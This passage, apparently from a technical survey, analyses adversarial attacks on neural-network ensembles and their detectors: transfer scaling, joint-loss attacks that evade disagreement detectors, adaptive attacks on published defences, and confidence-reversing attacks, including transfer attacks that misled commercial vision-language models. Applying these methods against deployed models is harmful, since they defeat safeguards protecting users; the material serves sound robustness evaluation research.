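For example, suppose the average losses are 0.1 each, $\ell_{\min}$ is 5, and $B$ and $\epsilon$ are 1. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the bound is 8% for identical gradient directions and 7.2% for orthogonal ones. Raising $\beta$ to 3 increases the bound for orthogonal gradients to 68%. Smoothness can matter far more than orthogonality. The worst-case definition of $\ell_{\min}$ also makes the condition hard to meet. If either network already confidently assigns even one input to the target class, $\ell_{\min}$ is close to zero and the bound no longer applies.

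*TRS* also proves a lower bound, which implies that smooth networks with very similar gradients must share many adversarial examples. But dissimilar gradients do not prevent transfer unless the networks are smooth, because two sufficiently jagged decision boundaries can run close together and still cross at right angles almost everywhere.

*TRS* therefore penalises the absolute cosine between members' gradients and the largest gradient length found in a neighbourhood of each training image. It uses the absolute value because pushing the cosine towards −1 would produce members that contradict each other rather than independently useful ones. The table gives accuracy on MNIST digits under white-box attack. The elastic-net attack has no fixed budget and balances the size of the change to the input against the chance of success.

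| Training method | 50-step PGD, ε = 0.1 (%) | 50-step PGD, ε = 0.15 (%) | Elastic-net attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal gradients only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| Orthogonal gradients, with a length penalty only at the training images | 73.4 | 30.2 | 6.9 |
| DVERGE | 69.2 | 28.8 | 0.0 |
| TRS | 93.0 | 85.1 | 23.3 |

Orthogonal gradients alone gave no protection against PGD, as the theorem would suggest. The full method did much better, but a stronger setting of the elastic-net attack reduced its accuracy to 1.4%. The single MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues hardened was more accurate than this under PGD with twice the larger budget used against the ensemble. The papers use different architectures and attacks, but the comparison does not suggest that diversity is an easier way to achieve robustness than hardening one network. The ensemble results measure errors by the ensemble as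 a whole, not how often its members agreed on the wrong digit.

### When adding members does not help

Another way to make members differ is to train each on a different transformation of the images. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, examined a defence that draws on 72 transformations. Some, such as flips, shifts and rotations, are reversible, so an attacker can build a perturbation on the transformed image and map it back to the original. Others, such as compression and added noise, lose information.

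PGD examples transferred between members trained on reversible transformations 59.71% of the time on average. Attacking a single member reduced the whole ensemble's accuracy to 32.64% on average. The researchers also ranked members by how often their examples transferred and attacked the one with the highest rate, which they called the weakest member.

Combining the perturbations for several members made some attacks effective even though they had transferred poorly before. The combined attack lowered ensemble accuracy to about 20% with DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. Accuracy remained around 70% with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error.

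Irreversible transformations left accuracy at around 50% under PGD, about ten points higher than reversible ones. Adding more such members did not improve robustness, and Liao and colleagues concluded that the protection came from the transformations rather than the number of models. The gain may be partly an artefact, because the researchers could not map the combined attack back through an irreversible transformation and used transferred attacks instead. The contrast with DVERGE suggests that extra members help mainly when training makes their weaknesses different.

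### More sources and different architectures

An attacker can also add models. A separate group, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, varied the number of source models from 1 to 64 and tested targeted attacks on networks with other architectures. The budget was 8/255 per pixel. Success grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of sources $T$:

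$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C.$$

Each doubling of the number of sources therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, although the trend must level off before 100%. The slope α depended on the held-out architecture, and $C$ depended on the attack settings and target class. With few sources, the results varied widely depending on which models were chosen.

In a comparison of attack algorithms under these settings, the stronger one reached targeted success rates of 58–79% on three held-out networks. The 2016 experiments reached only 11–46%, even with much larger changes to the pixels. The two studies used different networks and images, but attacks on unseen models have clearly improved.

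Chuan Liu and colleagues also support the trend with a theorem. If the sources are independent draws from a population of models, the attack's average loss over that population approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/T$. The publicly available networks they used shared training data and were not independent draws, so the theorem does not predict the measured success rates.

The logarithmic trend appeared only with algorithms that reconcile the source models' gradients. When the researchers simply averaged the gradients of many ordinary networks, the gradients increasingly cancelled and the attack eventually stalled. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) had already found that differences between gradients can lead an attack to a poor solution, and reduced the gradients' variance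 to avoid this. A large ensemble may therefore look robust when tested with plain averaging but still be fooled by an attack with a better optimiser.

As the number of sources grew, the perturbations also began to look like the target object. Chuan Liu and colleagues think this happened because the attack had found features common to many models. The resemblance also suggests that transfer may not depend only on patterns that are meaningless to people. With a large enough budget, the attack amounts to drawing the target object, so the members' agreement on that class is no longer clearly an error.

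Attacks transfer less well between different architectures. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), an attack using four source models succeeded about 78% of the time on two convolutional networks but only 30–34% of the time on two vision transformers. Mixing architectures may therefore protect an ensemble better than random starts do. An attacker can also mix architectures, as Chen and colleagues did by using two convolutional networks and two transformers as sources. They gave more weight to whichever source produced steps that also worked on the others. On CIFAR-10, this raised average success on held-out networks by more than 15% over the method of Xiong and colleagues.

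Attacks can also transfer between models that differ even more. Chuan Liu and colleagues used twelve CLIP image encoders to attack commercial models that describe images in text. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, between 52% and 99% of the altered images led GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to mention the target object, depending on the object. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the range was 42–91%. Halving the budget reduced the ranges to 22–58% for GPT-4o and 18–56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because another language model judged the descriptions and these commercial systems are now old, the figures are weak evidence about current systems. But they show that an attacker can sometimes fool a model without knowing its architecture or training data.

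Keeping members secret protects the system even less if the attacker can query it. The method in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* uses the target model's outputs to adjust the weight of each source model. With 20 source models, it needed an average of three queries for a successful targeted attack, too few for a limit on repeated queries to stop it.

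## Attacks on detectors that rely on disagreement

An attacker with access to every member can optimise directly for an input that makes them all give the same wrong answer. The protection a detector offers then depends on how much further the attacker must move the input than for a single network, which researchers have measured for only a few detectors. Most attacks on ensembles aim only to make the combined prediction wrong. This is easier because the members don't all have to agree, but their disagreement may reveal the attack.

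### Making agreement part of the objective

The general method puts every member and the detector into one loss. For a target class *t*, the attacker looks for the altered input $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\left[\sum_{m=1}^{M} J(f_m(x'),t) + \lambda\max\big(0,\ s(x')-\tau\big)\right].$$

Here $J$ is a penalty that shrinks as member $m$ moves towards the target class, $s$ is the detector's score and $\tau$ is its threshold. The last term drops to zero once the score is below the threshold, so it no longer affects the optimisation. The constant $c$ sets the weight given to success relative to the size of the change. The attacker tries several values of $c$ and keeps the smallest change that works.

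When the detector's score measures disagreement, the attack often does not need the detector term, because making every ensemble member nearly certain of the target also removes their disagreement.

Choosing a fixed target matters more. Before the attack, the members agree on the correct label. If the loss rewards error and agreement separately, the two terms conflict, because the input usually has to pass through a region of disagreement before the members agree on a new label. A fixed target largely removes this conflict because every member's penalty pushes the input towards the same class.

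Tramèr and colleagues attacked a speech-recognition detector that transcribes both a whole recording and its opening part, and rejects the recording if the two transcripts don't match. They pulled both transcripts towards the sentence they wanted. Pulling the partial transcript towards the current full one would have created a conflict between producing that sentence and matching the transcripts, because the full transcript was still changing. The attack produced the sentence and passed the detector every time. The median peak change to the waveform was 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 without the detector.

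An attacker can also perturb an input until its internal features match those of a clean image from another class. Any statistic a detector computes from those features will then look normal. Tramèr and colleagues used this approach to defeat a CIFAR-10 classifier and its built-in detector on every attempt. Against an ensemble, the attacker could match each member's features to those of the same clean image, and the members would then disagree about as much as they do on that image.

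### Specialists that must all agree

He and colleagues applied the joint loss to specialists+1, a defence by Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné that was designed to make members disagree under attack. For each MNIST digit, one specialist network covers the digits it is most often confused with under attack, and another covers the rest. A generalist covers all ten. Ten specialists cover each digit, so up to eleven networks can vote for it. An attack that makes the generalist classify a 4 as a 9 should fail to fool all the specialists, and the low share of votes for 9 would expose it.

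The researchers chose target digits at random and summed the penalties of the generalist and every specialist that could output the target. Every attempt succeeded, and all the eligible networks voted for the wrong digit. The mean $\ell_2$ distortion was 2.50, or about 0.09 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean was only 1.86 for the 33 examples whose target was a digit that attacks commonly confuse with the original, even though the defence should have been strongest in these cases.

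The overall distortion is 81.2% above that for a single classifier, so the ensemble did make the attack harder. In the linear model of transfer, eleven members with a pairwise cosine of about 0.23 would have the same effect, and adding more such members could never raise the distortion above about 2.1 times that for a single classifier. The ensemble's true benefit may be smaller. The 81.2% increase implies a baseline of 1.38, which matches the paper's figure for untargeted attacks on an undefended MNIST network. If that is the baseline, some of the increase comes from targeting a random digit and not from the specialists.

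Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020) revisited the defence in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, with a new voting rule and new tests. The table gives the share of white-box attacks that produced a wrong label with enough confidence to avoid rejection. The fast gradient attacks, which move every pixel by the same amount along the sign of the gradient, used two steps, while the iterative version used ten smaller ones.

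| Dataset and attack | Single network (%) | Ordinary ensemble of five (%) | Specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast gradient | 89.94 | 71.58 | 45.15 |
| MNIST, targeted fast gradient | 66.16 | 50.64 | 27.43 |
| MNIST, iterative | 66.84 | 48.62 | 13.63 |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient | 86.16 | 42.65 | 34.10 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted fast gradient | 81.38 | 13.96 | 7.43 |
| CIFAR-10, iterative | 93.93 | 45.78 | 34.20 |

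The specialists did best in every row, but the attacks are too weak for this result to refute He and colleagues. On MNIST, a third of the iterative attacks failed even against the single network, whose only defence was a confidence threshold. None of the attacks used the joint loss that had previously fooled the specialists. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ensemble provided most of the improvement.

Abbasi and colleagues' closest test to the original attack used the Carlini–Wagner method, the same kind of optimiser that He and colleagues used, on 100 MNIST images. They built the examples on a separate specialist ensemble, so the test measured transfer by an attacker without the defender's weights. Their detector accepted 26% of the examples, though they point out that some of the accepted digits were distorted enough to mislead a person. The paper reports no test in which the attacker had both the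 weights and this stronger optimiser.

### Three detectors at once

A defender could instead combine detectors that look for different signs of attack. He et al. combined three such detectors on CIFAR-10. The first is a separate network trained to distinguish clean images from attacked ones, and the second does the same using the outputs of the classifier's inner layers. The third measures how densely the final-layer features of clean training images cluster around those of the input. The system rejects an image if any of the three flags it.

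To attack all three, the researchers treated "adversarial" as one more class. Let $F(x)_i$ be the classifier's raw output, or logit, for class *i* of *N*. Let $D(x)$ be the largest of the three detectors' raw outputs, which is positive if at least one flags the image. The new classifier is

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} F(x)_i & i \le N, \\ (D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j F(x)_j & i = N+1. \end{cases}$$

If the highest logit is 8 and $D$ is 0.5, the extra class gets the highest score, 12, so the system rejects the image. If $D$ is −0.5, the extra class scores only 4, so the system keeps the classifier's prediction. The construction works as long as the highest logit is positive. An ordinary targeted attack on $G$, aimed at any wrong class other than the extra one, then fools the classifier and evades every detector at the same time.

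The mean distortion rose from 0.11 on the undefended network to 0.18. A distortion of 0.18 changes a typical pixel value by less than one brightness level out of 255. To find out why three detectors added so little, He and colleagues built examples against each one alone and tried them on the others.

| Detector the attacker built the example against | Also evades the separate network (%) | Also evades the inner-layer network (%) | Also evades the density estimate (%) |
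|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | 100 | 43 | 96 |
| Inner-layer network | 51 | 100 | 92 |
| Density estimate | 21 | 18 | 100 |

The density estimate added almost nothing, because nearly every example that evaded one of the other detectors evaded it too. Of the examples built against the inner-layer network alone, 51% evaded one of the remaining detectors and 92% evaded the other, so at least 43% must have evaded all three. Detectors that rely on different signs can evidently fail on many of the same examples.

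### One network compared with itself

Some detectors measure disagreement among a single network's predictions. Feature squeezing runs a classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a smoothed copy, and flags the image if any two sets of probabilities differ too much. In its developers' tests against static attacks, a version that compared only the original and the smoothed copy was right 98.80% of the time on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10.

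Reducing the colour levels rounds each pixel, so a small change to the input usually has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which a defence leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains why gradient masking gives false reassurance. The optimiser fails, but the harmful inputs still exist and a different search may find them.

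He and colleagues avoided the problem by taking gradients from only the original and the smoothed copy. They then kept the images that passed the complete detector, including the rounding. The attack succeeded on every image in both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had a mean disagreement score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for the clean originals.

The defence still increased the distortion an attack needed. On MNIST, the mean distortion was 4.76, about 3.4 times the figure for an undefended network, but only 23.3% more than for colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the combined defence took less distortion to defeat than colour reduction alone (0.601 against 0.945), probably because the attack on colour reduction had not found the smallest change that would work. These measurements show how much distortion is enough for an attack, but a better optimiser may need less.

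Monte Carlo dropout treats random runs of one network as ensemble members. Carlini and Wagner found it the hardest to evade of the ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, although they did evade it. *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis, 2019) cites the success of dropout detectors where other defences had failed.

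Randomness makes the attack harder because the members change on every run. The standard answer is to average the gradient over many random runs at each step:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla J\big(h_k(x'),\,t\big).$$

Here $h_k$ is the network in run *k*, with that run's units switched off. The attacker then optimises what the runs have in common. Tramèr and colleagues found that one defence had passed its adaptive test because its designers averaged the results of several failed attacks, a much weaker method than averaging the gradients within one attack.

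Sheikholeslami and colleagues refined dropout detection by choosing, for each input, the sampling probabilities that minimize the network's uncertainty. This reduces false alarms because more clean images fall below the threshold. They expect attacked images to stay uncertain because those images lie away from natural ones, and they support this with experiments, not a proof. An attacker who includes the variance in the loss searches for images that violate this expectation.

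### Training members to disagree

Ordinary training doesn't ask the members to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, added that requirement. Their loss has one term for errors on clean images and another for agreement on copies with random noise:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\ln p_n(y \mid x) + \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n<m} p_n(\tilde x)\cdot p_m(\tilde x).$$

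Here $\tilde x$ is the noisy copy, and the dot product is large when two members assign high probability to the same class. At test time, each of the five members ranks the classes, counting 0 for its first choice, 1 for its second and so on. The detector adds up the ranks for each class and rejects the image if the lowest total is above a threshold, which was 5 on CIFAR-10. An image can therefore pass even if the class with the lowest total is every member's second choice.

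In the paper's main result, the detector caught 68.1% of white-box Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10. The attacker had the networks' weights, but the attack's loss had no term for the detector. The attack maximised the members' summed logits for the wrong class, which encourages agreement but does not require it, because a few members with very high logits can outweigh the rest. The attack was therefore at best partly adaptive to the detector, although it was white-box for the networks.

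Bagnall and colleagues did include agreement in the loss for two simpler attacks. Only the basic iterative method, a version of PGD without the random start, had much success. The last column below, calculated from the two before it, shows the share of all images that the detector accepted and the ensemble got wrong.

| White-box test on CIFAR-10 | Agreement in the loss? | Detected (%) | Accuracy on accepted images (%) | Undetected errors (%) |
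|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 4.6 | 83.9 | 15 |
| Carlini–Wagner | no | 68.1 | 6.3 | 30 |
| DeepFool | no | 42.6 | 38.6 | 35 |
| Basic iterative | no | 48.8 | 2.0 | 50 |
| Basic iterative, λ = 0.27 | yes | 27.1 | 32.2 | 49 |
| Basic iterative, λ = 1 | yes | 7.9 | 59.4 | 37 |

The headline figure of 68.1% comes from the least successful of the three attacks that ignored the detector. Adding the agreement term cut detection from 48.8% to 27.1%, but it did not produce more undetected errors, because more images kept their correct label. With a weight of 1 on agreement, the ensemble classified most of the attacked images correctly. Error and agreement conflict when the attacker rewards both without a fixed target, because the members can easily agree by keeping the correct answer. The paper doesn't report a targeted attack that sums the members' separate losses, as He and colleagues'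 attack did, so the headline figure is little evidence of how the detector would perform against one.

The extra sensitivity led the detector to wrongly flag 39.2% of CIFAR-10 images with harmless random noise, compared with 4.6% of clean images.

### Three ensembles that seemed to resist attack

Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues got around were ensembles, all with results on CIFAR-10.

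| Defence | Original accuracy under attack | Main flaw in the evaluation | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP (ensemble diversity training) | 48.4% at ε = 0.01 | The attacks stopped too early | 0% at ε = 0.01 |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% at ε = 0.031 | Unstable arithmetic masked the gradients | Below 5% at ε = 0.031 |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | No attack tailored to the ensemble | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 |

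ADP rewards members for giving different probabilities to the classes other than the correct one. Its original evaluation used many attacks, but several were close variants of PGD with ten steps, each a tenth of epsilon. Such an attack starts from the original image, so it can reach a perturbation of epsilon only if every step goes in the same direction. The results also looked odd because, at an epsilon of 0.02, the ensemble scored 30.4% and a leading adversarially trained network scored 27.8%.

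Tripling the attack's step size reduced ADP's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. A different attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the ensemble already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it reduced accuracy to 0%.

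The error-correcting defence gives each class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones. Each member learns to predict one digit, and the ensemble chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs. The original paper reported almost 40% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than guess among ten classes. The attack used in the paper must therefore have been failing for some reason other than the defence's robustness.

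Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to the code, which squashed each member's output into the range from 0 to 1 and then took logarithms twice, with another normalisation in between. They removed these operations and attacked the raw outputs, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts per class, reduced it to below 5%.

EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, two of which store their weights and activations with only a few bits. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by running PGD for 100 steps on the average of the three networks' probabilities. This loss doesn't quite match the vote, since two networks can win even if the third gives the wrong class no probability, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. It did so with a smaller perturbation budget than the 0.1 used in the original evaluation. A larger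 budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so EMPIR's true accuracy at 0.1 is also at most 1.5%.

All three attacks aimed to cause a wrong prediction, and none required the ensemble members to agree. Tramèr and colleagues leave it to the reader to determine whether the error-correcting ensemble would be more robust if it rejected every input that didn't exactly match a codeword. That version would be a disagreement detector, and an accuracy near zero under attack doesn't show how easily an attacker could evade the detector.

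### Wrong on average, with most members right

An attack can fool an ensemble without evading its detector. The attack in *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) fooled eight-member ensembles that average their members' probabilities, even when five members still gave the correct label. Suppose there are two classes, and three members give the wrong one a probability of 0.99 while the other five give it 0.4. The average is 0.62, so the ensemble chooses the wrong class. But the predictive entropy is 0.66 nats, so a detector with a threshold of 0.3 would reject the input. To avoid rejection, the attacker would have to fool more members, and the published accuracy figures don't reflect that added difficulty.

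Yu and colleagues designed an attack that weights each member's gradient according to how easily that member can help change the ensemble's prediction, and updates the weights as it runs. They did this because methods for training diverse members can themselves cause gradient masking. When the members' gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel in the sum. Converting logits into probabilities adds to the problem. If a network's top logit leads the others by 20, its probability is within about two billionths of 1, and the gradient of the usual loss is almost zero.

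The table covers ensembles of eight models that decide by majority vote. Majority voting is closer to a disagreement detector than averaging is, because an attack succeeds only if about half the members err. The perturbation budget is 0.01, or roughly 2.5/255. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They tested it on more than 50 published models and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in every case but one.

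| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | 500 steps of PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Strongest version of MORA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 93.28 | 12.53 | 9.21 | 1.65 |
| GAL | 92.37 | 49.56 | 31.39 | 20.16 |
| DVERGE | 91.58 | 53.72 | 50.04 | 46.10 |
| TRS | 72.05 | 14.57 | 11.85 | 10.69 |

The standard suite overestimated the accuracy under attack of GAL, which trains ensemble members to have different gradients, by eleven points. A general-purpose test can therefore miss weaknesses specific to ensembles. TRS may look worse here than it should, because Yu and colleagues had to retrain it and its clean accuracy was low.

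DVERGE, which trains each member on patterns that fool the others, kept most of its robustness at a small budget of 0.01, but its accuracy fell to 11.47% at 0.02. With adversarial training added, larger DVERGE ensembles were slightly less robust, although their clean accuracy was higher. At a budget of 0.03, the strongest attack left 42.65% accuracy with three members and 39.35% with eight when the ensemble averaged its members' probabilities.

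### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a more recent defence that builds its ensemble inside one network. The defence feeds the network several resolutions of the same image and combines predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan observed that these layers partly resisted attacks on the network as a whole. Attacks on the complete system also produced changes that resembled the target class, which seemed to indicate real robustness.

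Later that year, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued that the defence's random noise and its way of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. They reported that an adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. But Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that their code mistakenly measured the 8/255 limit on changes to the image from the previous round's image instead of the original. Because the attack ran for up to 20 rounds, the total change could reach 160/255. Fort measured 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four.

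Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the error, but their corrected paper still concludes that the defence is not robust. Fort's own attack, with the limit enforced, left a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ensemble could therefore still be wrong on almost 80% of the attacked images. Fort used all 54 layers of a larger network, whereas Zhang and colleagues had attacked a small demonstration version, so the two results are for different models. A figure from one attack is also only an upper bound on robustness, and Fort helped invent the defence he was attacking.

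Fort also questioned whether all of these errors should count, because some of the altered images fool people as well. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people labelled a house as a road, as the model had, and the sea as a mountain. But two selected images and a restricted list of answers are not enough to tell how often people are fooled, and errors on images that people still recognise would count in any case.

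No independent measurement since then appears to have settled how robust the stronger version is. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a paper on methods for testing robustness, notes that testing at one fixed budget can make a failed attack look like robustness. Testing this defence at several budgets would address both disputes. High accuracy at very large budgets would point to gradient masking, while errors at budgets well below 8/255 would be harder to attribute to a real change in what the image shows.

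## Attacks on the confidence score itself

An attacker can do damage by changing a system's confidence without changing its predicted labels. When a system refers its least certain cases to people, its safety depends on how it ranks its predictions by confidence. An attacker can reverse that ranking with small changes to the inputs while accuracy stays the same. An attacker can also alter images that the system should reject, raising its confidence until it accepts them. Deep ensembles have proved vulnerable to both attacks. Some theorists expected Bayesian neural networks, which average over a distribution of weights, to do better, but the experiments that seemed to confirm this contained coding errors.

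### Reversing the order of confidence

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv present Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), which they designed to preserve every predicted label.

1. Compare the model's prediction with the true label.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence in its prediction with respect to the pixels, and keep only the signs.
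3. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel by ε against the gradient, which lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel by ε along the gradient, which raises the confidence.
4. If the predicted label has not changed, stop. Otherwise halve ε and repeat step 3 from the original image, up to 15 times.
5. If no ε preserves the label, leave the image alone.

ACE needs only one gradient computation per image. An ensemble's confidence is the average probability its members assign to the predicted class, so ACE targets the combined prediction rather than the members' disagreement.

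Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage with the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If $g_i$ is 1 when the system answers input *i*, and $e_i$ is 1 when its prediction is wrong, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_i e_i g_i}{\sum_i g_i}.$$

For example, a CIFAR-10 network with about 95% accuracy had a selective risk of about 0.5% when it answered the 80% of images on which it was most confident. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

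The overall error rate *r* determines the best and worst possible AURC. The AURC is $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$ if all the correct answers rank first, $r$ if the ranking is random, and $r - r\ln r$ if all the wrong answers rank first. An ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks, a common type of image classifier, was wrong on 22.4% of ImageNet images. Multiplied by 1,000, as in the paper, its AURC would be 27 for a perfect ranking, 224 for a random one and 559 for a fully reversed one.

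The table gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, under white-box attack.

| Model | No attack | ε = 0.00005 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 69.9 | 86.1 | 269.0 | 555.4 |
| Ensemble of three | 65.3 | 74.4 | 176.9 | 533.4 |
| Ensemble of five | 63.8 | 71.2 | 154.8 | 523.3 |
| Ensemble of ten | 63.0 | 68.8 | 133.7 | 510.5 |

At an ε of 0.005, the five-member ensemble's confidence ranking was almost fully reversed, although its accuracy was still 77.61%. Adding members helped against smaller perturbations. At an ε of 0.0005, the ten-member ensemble's AURC rose by about a third as much as the single network's, but at 0.005 it rose by nearly as much.

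An ε of 0.0005 is only about an eighth of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale, so saving the image in an ordinary file would round most of the change away. At 0.005, the attack on five members changed each pixel by 0.0033 on average, because it had to reduce ε for some images. That is about 0.8 of a level, which is closer to what an ordinary image file can store.

The attacker does not need the ensemble's weights. In black-box tests, Galil and El-Yaniv computed the gradient on a substitute ensemble and queried the real one only for its predicted labels. With substitutes of the same architecture, an ε of 0.005 raised the five-member ensemble's AURC to 279, which is worse than a random ranking. With substitutes of three other architectures, the AURC reached 182 at the same ε and 291 at an ε of 0.05. When the architectures matched, however, selective risk at coverages above 0.45 was slightly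 higher at an ε of 0.005 than at 0.05. The researchers think the larger single steps may have overshot, and that several smaller ones could correct this.

Galil and El-Yaniv's closest test of a disagreement score used Monte Carlo dropout, with the variance across ten random runs as the uncertainty. They compared an attack on the variance itself with one that switched dropout off and targeted the network's ordinary confidence. On MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, an ε of 0.005 raised the AURC from about 120 to 453 when the attack targeted variance and to 624 when it targeted ordinary confidence, out of a maximum of about 640 for this network. Attacking ordinary confidence therefore damaged the disagreement score more than attacking that score directly. The researchers suggest that ordinary confidence lets the attacker target an image's distance from the decision boundary more directly.

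Training a network to decide when to abstain did not prevent the attack either. One such network, SelectiveNet, classified 65% of CIFAR-10 images with an error rate of 0.12%. At the same coverage and an ε of 0.005, ACE raised the error rate to about 8%.

ACE requires knowing which predictions are wrong, and a real attacker may not have the true labels, though an accurate model of their own could supply good guesses. Some attackers would not need the labels. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of someone who wants to bankrupt a lender and raises the confidence of every approval, whether or not the borrower can repay. Their experiments also altered every test image, but an attacker who controls only their own submissions cannot lower the system's confidence in anyone else's. Raising confidence without changing the predicted label helps such an attacker only where the model is already wrong.

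Galil and El-Yaniv propose but do not test a simple version of the attack for regression, where each ensemble member predicts a number and the variance of their predictions serves as the uncertainty. The attack would treat predictions with a loss above the median as wrong and lower their variance, and raise the variance of the others.

### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, attacked OOD images, which have no correct label to preserve. Their attack finds the class that the model already considers most likely and makes the model more confident in it. With cross-entropy as the loss, the attacker solves

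$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; -\log \bar p(\hat y \mid x + \delta), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_c \bar p(c \mid x).$$

An attacker can make an out-of-distribution input look in-distribution by raising the ensemble's confidence in any class. The class the ensemble already ranks highest usually requires the smallest change to the input. In one example, an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 classified a photographed digit 6 as a dog, and after the attack its confidence in that label was above 90%.

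The system rejected an image when its highest averaged probability was below 0.9. Zeng and colleagues compared ensembles with three single-network methods. DUQ compares an image's internal features with typical features for each class. DUE and SNGP add a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty normally grows with distance from the training data. The table gives the share of SVHN digits that each system rejected after training on CIFAR-10. Members of the two robust ensembles were trained on attacked images, and the table gives the training budget in brackets.

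| Method | No attack | ε = 0.016 | ε = 0.031 | ε = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.53 | 0.43 or 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Robust ensemble (0.016) | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Robust ensemble (0.031) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| DUQ | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| DUE | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| SNGP | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Zeng and colleagues report two different figures, 0.43 and 0.39, for the plain ensemble at 0.016. A larger problem is that they used a weaker attack on the ensembles. The captions describe a ten-step attack, but according to the text, the researchers reduced it to a single step for ensembles because they had trained the robust members on single-step attacks. SNGP's drop from 0.90 to 0.02 under ten steps therefore does not show that ensembles are more robust than SNGP.

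The plain ensemble's results suggest that the attack was weak. The rejection rate was 0.43 at a budget of 0.016 but rose to 0.76 at the largest budget, where the best attack must do at least as well because it can still use the smaller perturbations. Zeng and colleagues suggest that each dataset has its own optimal range for ε. A more specific explanation is that the attack moves the pixels by the whole budget in a single step, following a gradient that is reliable only near the starting point. DUE's flat results also look more like a stalled optimiser than robustness, especially since the attack cut DUE's rejection rate from 0.69 to 0.01 on NotMNIST letters.

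Even without an attack, the plain ensemble accepted 47% of the digits. The robust ensembles rejected far more of them, but a system that rejected everything would score 1.00 in every column, and the paper doesn't report how many ordinary CIFAR-10 images the robust ensembles rejected.

### Copying the outputs of a familiar image

Matching a clean image's internal features, as Tramèr and colleagues did to defeat a CIFAR-10 detector, also works for OOD images. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, start from an OOD image and choose a familiar image, $x_{\text{in}}$, to imitate. They then adjust the OOD image to minimise

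$$J(x_{\text{out}}) = \|f(x_{\text{out}}) - f(x_{\text{in}})\|_2^2,$$

while keeping it within a fixed distance of where it began. Here *f* can be a network's internal features or its logits. For an ensemble, *f* lists the logits of every member.

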